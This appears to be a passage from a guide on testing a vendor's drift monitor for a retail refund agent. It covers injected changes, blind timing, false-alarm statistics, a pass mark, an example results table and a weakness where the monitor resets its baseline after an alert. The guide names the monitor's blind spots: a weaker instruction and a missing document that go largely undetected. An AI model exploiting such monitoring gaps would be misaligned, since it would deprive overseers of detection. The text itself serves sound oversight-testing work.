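The retailer should first confirm that each change affects the agent's behavior. If the new wording about the deadline doesn't lead to more late refunds, the monitor has no failure to detect. The test conversations should start with real customers' messages and include some late requests, gift-card orders and requests for more than $100. For a harder test, the retailer can send only a fifth of the conversations to the cheaper model.

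The monitor should use the same thresholds and sample the same share of conversations as it will in live use. The retailer should start each change at a random time without telling the seller. If the copy handles conversations faster than the live agent, the retailer should count the conversations before an alert instead of the hours. If an alert comes after the copy has handled 5,000 conversations in one afternoon, the live agent would take about a day and a half to handle the same number.

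The retailer also needs to run the copy unchanged, because a monitor that raises enough false alarms will appear to catch everything. The monitor that sends 100 prompts an hour, with a 1 percent false alarm rate per prompt, has a 63 percent chance of raising an alarm in any hour, whether or not the agent has changed. The retailer should also include a few harmless edits, such as a new greeting, to see whether they cause alerts.

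The parties should agree on a pass mark beforehand. Suppose the monitor has to detect each change within 48 hours in at least four of five runs. For any one change, a monitor that detects it 90 percent of the time would pass with a probability of 92 percent, while one that detects it half the time would pass with a probability of 19 percent. The results might look like this:

| Change | Runs with an alert within 48 hours | Median time to the alert |
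|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model | 5 of 5 | 2 hours |
| Weaker instruction | 2 of 5 | 31 hours |
| Missing document | 0 of 5 | No alert |
| Higher refund limit | 5 of 5 | 6 hours |
| No change | 1 of 15 | 20 hours |

The monitor passes on the cheaper model and the higher limit, but its two alerts for the weaker instruction may have been false alarms. It raised three alerts across the five runs with the weaker instruction and the 15 runs without a change. If it couldn't detect the weaker instruction at all, at least two of those three alerts would still fall in the five runs about 14 percent of the time by chance. The 15 runs without a change lasted 30 days in total and produced one false alarm, so the true rate could be almost five a month. The monitor detected the cheaper model in all five runs, but its true detection rate for that change could still be as low as 48 percent.

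The retailer should leave at least one change in place after the alert. When Stability Monitor detects a change, it adopts the latest answers as its new baseline. This prevents repeated alerts about the same change, but a refund monitor that worked this way would then treat late refunds as normal. The retailer should ask the seller to keep a second baseline from the last audit.

In this example, the seller could detect the weaker instruction by grading more late requests, and the missing document by adding prompts about gift cards. The retailer should then test with new cases, as it should after any repair, by weakening a different instruction and removing a different page.
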